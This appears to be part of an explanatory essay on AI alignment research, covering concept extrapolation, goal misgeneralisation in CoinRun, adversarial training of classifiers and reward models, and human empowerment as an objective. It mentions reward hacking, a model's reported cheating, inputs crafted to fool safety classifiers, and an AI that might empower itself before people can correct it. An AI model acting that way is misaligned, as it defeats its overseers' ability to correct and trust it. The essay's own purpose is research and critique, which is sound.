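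In Lee and colleagues' illustration, all the cows in the training images stand on grass and all the camels on sand. One head may learn to recognise the animal and the other the background. A single labelled photograph of a cow in a desert shows which head is right.

They tested this on photographs of birds, keeping only training images that showed land birds over land and water birds over water. DivDis was right 82.4% of the time on the combination of bird and background where it did worst, compared with 34.8% for a pair of networks trained separately. It did better with four labels from the new setting than two other methods did with 128. It also detected tumours in images from an unfamiliar hospital with 90.4% accuracy, compared with 86.7% for the next best method. Each training step took about twice as much computing as usual. But on a collection of celebrity faces, its accuracy for the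 hardest group was 55%, while a competing method reached 81% after its designers had used labels for the misleading feature to tune it.

#### Faces, tanks and coins

Aligned AI, a company where Armstrong worked, devised a test that is very close to Hibbard's original proposal. Its training images show smiling faces with the word "HAPPY" written across them and unsmiling faces with the word "SAD". A classifier trained on these may learn to read the word and ignore the face. Aligned AI considers neither label safe for a smiling face marked "SAD", because the people who supplied the images might have wanted a detector of emotions or a reader of text. It proposes that the algorithm learn both classifiers and ask a person about such an image. The answer shows which concept was intended, which also determines how to label all the other ambiguous images.

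A commenter described the task more simply, saying that an algorithm could sort the unlabelled images into four groups and find the two that resemble the labelled ones. That would leave only two ways to assign the other two groups. He argued that if such sorting fails, this suggests two classifiers won't be enough to prepare an AI for every ambiguity it may meet.

Leask, Armstrong and Gorman, in *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*, recreated the tank story with the weather reversed. They trained an image classifier on pictures of tanks on bright days and forests on dark days, which it separated perfectly. On new pictures without this bias, it judged largely by brightness and put more pictures without tanks than with them on the "tank" side. Their algorithm then used the new, unlabelled pictures to find a second rule that fitted the original labels. The two pictures on which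 the rules differed most were enough to show that the second rule was about tanks, and this rule classified the new pictures correctly. A reader said he didn't know what to make of the result without technical details, and was promised a later paper.

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) applied the same algorithm to an agent playing the video game in which Langosco and colleagues' agent had run past the coin. Their agent explored 50 levels with the coin in random places, receiving no reward. The algorithm compared these levels with the original training data and produced two candidate rewards, one for reaching the right-hand side and the other for getting the coin. A person looked at one image for each candidate and chose the coin. The agent then trained on that reward for 100,000 steps.

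In 50,000 new levels, a simple program that always moved right got the coin 55.5% of the time, the standard agent 59.1%, and the agent with one human answer 71.7%. A cautious version, which maximised the average of the two rewards without asking a human, got it 65.4% of the time. In one level, the standard agent jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely, while the agent with the human answer turned back for the coin.

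Armstrong and colleagues conclude that goal misgeneralisation is solvable. Their result is good evidence that one bit of human feedback can correct a goal when the algorithm has already found the right candidate goals. It is weaker evidence that the algorithm will usually find them, because the game has two obvious candidates and the company kept the algorithm secret. The agent also trained on levels with displaced coins, which the standard agent never did, though only for 100,000 steps, compared with 200 million in the original training.

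#### Dependence on unlabelled data

Independent tests show that published methods depend heavily on the unlabelled data. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) compared DivDis with D-BAT, which pushes classifiers to give opposite answers on every unlabelled image. D-BAT worked best when the misleading feature pointed to the wrong answer in all the unlabelled images, and DivDis worked best when it did so in half of them. At other proportions, accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points. Using the second-best combination of network and pretraining lowered accuracy by up to 20 points. Benoit and colleagues could also choose unlabelled data that made one type of network succeed and another guess at random, and different data that reversed the result. Learning more than two classifiers brought no meaningful improvement.

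They also assumed that somebody always picks the best classifier at the end. If the right concept isn't among the candidates, a person's answers can't select it.

For the household robot, the unlabelled frames would have to include cases where people look happy but aren't, or are happy but don't look it. These cases would also have to appear in suitable proportions, which the designers can't know beforehand. Even then, two classifiers that see only frames can't disagree about a poster that looks exactly like a real scene. They could disagree if they also received the robot's record of its actions, but a person would then have to recognise from the robot's question that one of the two scenes was fake.

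### Value generalisation

In 2026 Armstrong restated his programme as **value generalisation**, the ability to extend human values correctly to situations that neither people nor the AI have met before. He argues that most of the standard alignment failures are failures of this ability. For instance, an AI that seizes its own reward signal is still pursuing a high signal in a new situation, where it can set the signal itself.

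He treats values separately from other concepts because an AI can discard an ordinary concept that no longer helps it predict the world, as scientists discarded the idea of a vital force. But an AI whose task is to prevent suffering must keep the concept of suffering even if its physics doesn't use it, and work out what suffering corresponds to in its new model of the world.

Armstrong wants to develop the ability in stages. At first, an AI would only recognise when a new situation matters for its values, and stop. It would then learn to work out which concepts bear on the situation, so that it could ask a useful question. Eventually it would need less and less help. He also suggests that if an interpretation of a goal suddenly becomes very easy to satisfy, it is probably a poor stand-in for the real goal. This test would flag the poster, but it would also flag an effective new treatment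 for depression.

Armstrong calls his early results promising but has not published the methods. He prefers to do the work in a company rather than as open research, partly because he expects that the same ability would make AI systems more capable in general. Withholding the methods may be prudent, but it leaves other people with little to test.

Some readers doubted that language models lack the ability. One argued that they absorb human values from human writing, so their values extend about as far as people's own and become uncertain in the same places. Armstrong had offered a small test based on the story that Plato defined a human as a featherless biped and Diogenes held up a plucked chicken. He described the chicken to Anthropic's Claude as a small, pale, stupid fellow, and Claude took it for a human. Another reader answered that a few words carry far less information than the sight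 of a chicken, so the mistake is weak evidence about generalisation. That reply is fair, but the test exposes a weakness in any utility function that takes written descriptions of predicted futures as input, because its output depends on what the descriptions leave out.

The same reader asked how anyone could verify that an AI's actions served its moral goals. He cited GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating as a sign that training a model to succeed at tasks can change its aims even if it understands human concepts fairly well. Armstrong answered that a good theory of generalisation would let people test whether an AI extends human values at least as well as a person would, and to some extent prove it. The programme aims to find that theory, so his answer isn't yet reassuring.

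### Adversarial training

Concept extrapolation needs ambiguous inputs to appear, whereas adversarial training involves searching for a classifier's mistakes. For a concept like violence, people or other AI systems have to do the searching.

In 2022, Daniel Ziegler and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, used people to find a classifier's mistakes. A language model continued short pieces of fiction, and the classifier had to reject any continuation in which somebody was injured. Contractors wrote passages that described an injury but got past the classifier, sometimes with a tool that suggested which words to change. The researchers added these passages to the training data, retrained the classifier and repeated the process. The time a contractor needed to find a new mistake rose from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. The classifier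 performed no worse on ordinary text.

Redwood hoped for a classifier with no mistakes that anyone could find, and later acknowledged that it had fallen well short. Its network was small by today's standards, so the exact times are mainly of historical interest. They also measure how long a person takes to find a mistake, and a planner can compare millions of plans in the time a contractor takes to read one passage. In the best-of-N example, a round of training that removed 90% of exploits would let the robot compare only about ten times as many plans at the same risk.

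In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025), Alexander Bukharin and colleagues automated the search for answers that fool a reward model. They trained a language model to write poor answers that were unlike the reward model's training data but still scored highly. They used disagreement between reward models to identify such answers, then trained the reward model to score them lower. Language models trained with the improved reward model were less likely to exploit it.

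This is much cheaper than paying contractors, but it replaces human judgement with another network's output. As with Santurkar and colleagues' images, an input that fools one network may fool another. If two reward models overrate the same answer, a search for disagreement between them will miss it. People still have to check some of the answers that all the models rate highly.

Engineers can also search for training situations that expose a wrong goal, which an agent can learn even when the reward is correct. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) presents a method that chooses game levels where the agent's return falls furthest short of the best possible. An agent that ignores the coin does badly in levels where the coin has moved, so training gives it more of them. More advanced ways of finding and editing such levels generally reduced goal misgeneralisation further,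 but with one method of estimating the shortfall, even these did badly in a game about keys and chests. The approach also needs a correct reward to measure the shortfall. With a classifier that scores posters highest, it would give the robot extra practice in rooms where it had missed a chance to hang one.

### Human empowerment

The critic from the LessWrong discussion suggested avoiding the problem of teaching values by having the AI maximise human **empowerment**, meaning people's ability to bring about whatever they may turn out to want. He agreed that an AI with a crude measure of happiness as its goal would go wrong, perhaps by breeding docile, stupid and blissful people.

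Researchers usually measure empowerment in bits, as the most information that a person's choice of action A could carry about the resulting situation S′:

empowerment = max over p(A) of I(A; S′)

If every action has one predictable result, a person's empowerment is log₂ of the number of different situations she can bring about. A woman who can bring about 16 has 4 bits of empowerment, and one who can change nothing has none. The measure avoids some of the familiar exploits. Putting a poster in front of the robot's camera gives her no new options, and a drug that left her smiling in a chair would remove most of the options she has. Death reduces empowerment to zero. The AI also needs no detailed theory of her mind, since it can treat her as a black box that produces actions.

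The critic mainly argued that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and options. Very capable agents with different goals would therefore begin by doing similar things, and an AI that doesn't know what people want can help them by giving them the means to get it. He claimed this made empowerment the best possible stand-in for unknown goals and about as immune to Goodhart effects as any objective could be.

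The defender of Yudkowsky's position thought the concept was worth investigating but doubted that it would survive heavy optimisation. Another participant asked for a better explanation of such a large claim. The critic conceded that any practical version would be an approximation, which an optimiser might exploit to some degree.

Empowerment can be exploited even when it is computed exactly. If the robot gives the woman a lamp that she can set to any of a million shades, her empowerment rises by about 20 bits, while the freedom to decide whether to see her daughter adds only 1 bit. Designers could count only the options that matter to her, but that would require the account of her values that empowerment was meant to replace.

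The argument about shared means also doesn't show that people want means for their own sake. An agent that maximises options has a reason to preserve them but none to use them up, like the robot in Marklund and colleagues' example that prepared forever for the daughter's visit. If the woman spends her savings on a journey, or moves to a village she loves, she may have fewer choices afterwards and be glad of it. The critic also expected such an AI to empower itself before it empowered humanity. People might then lose the power to correct it before they could see how it treated their options.
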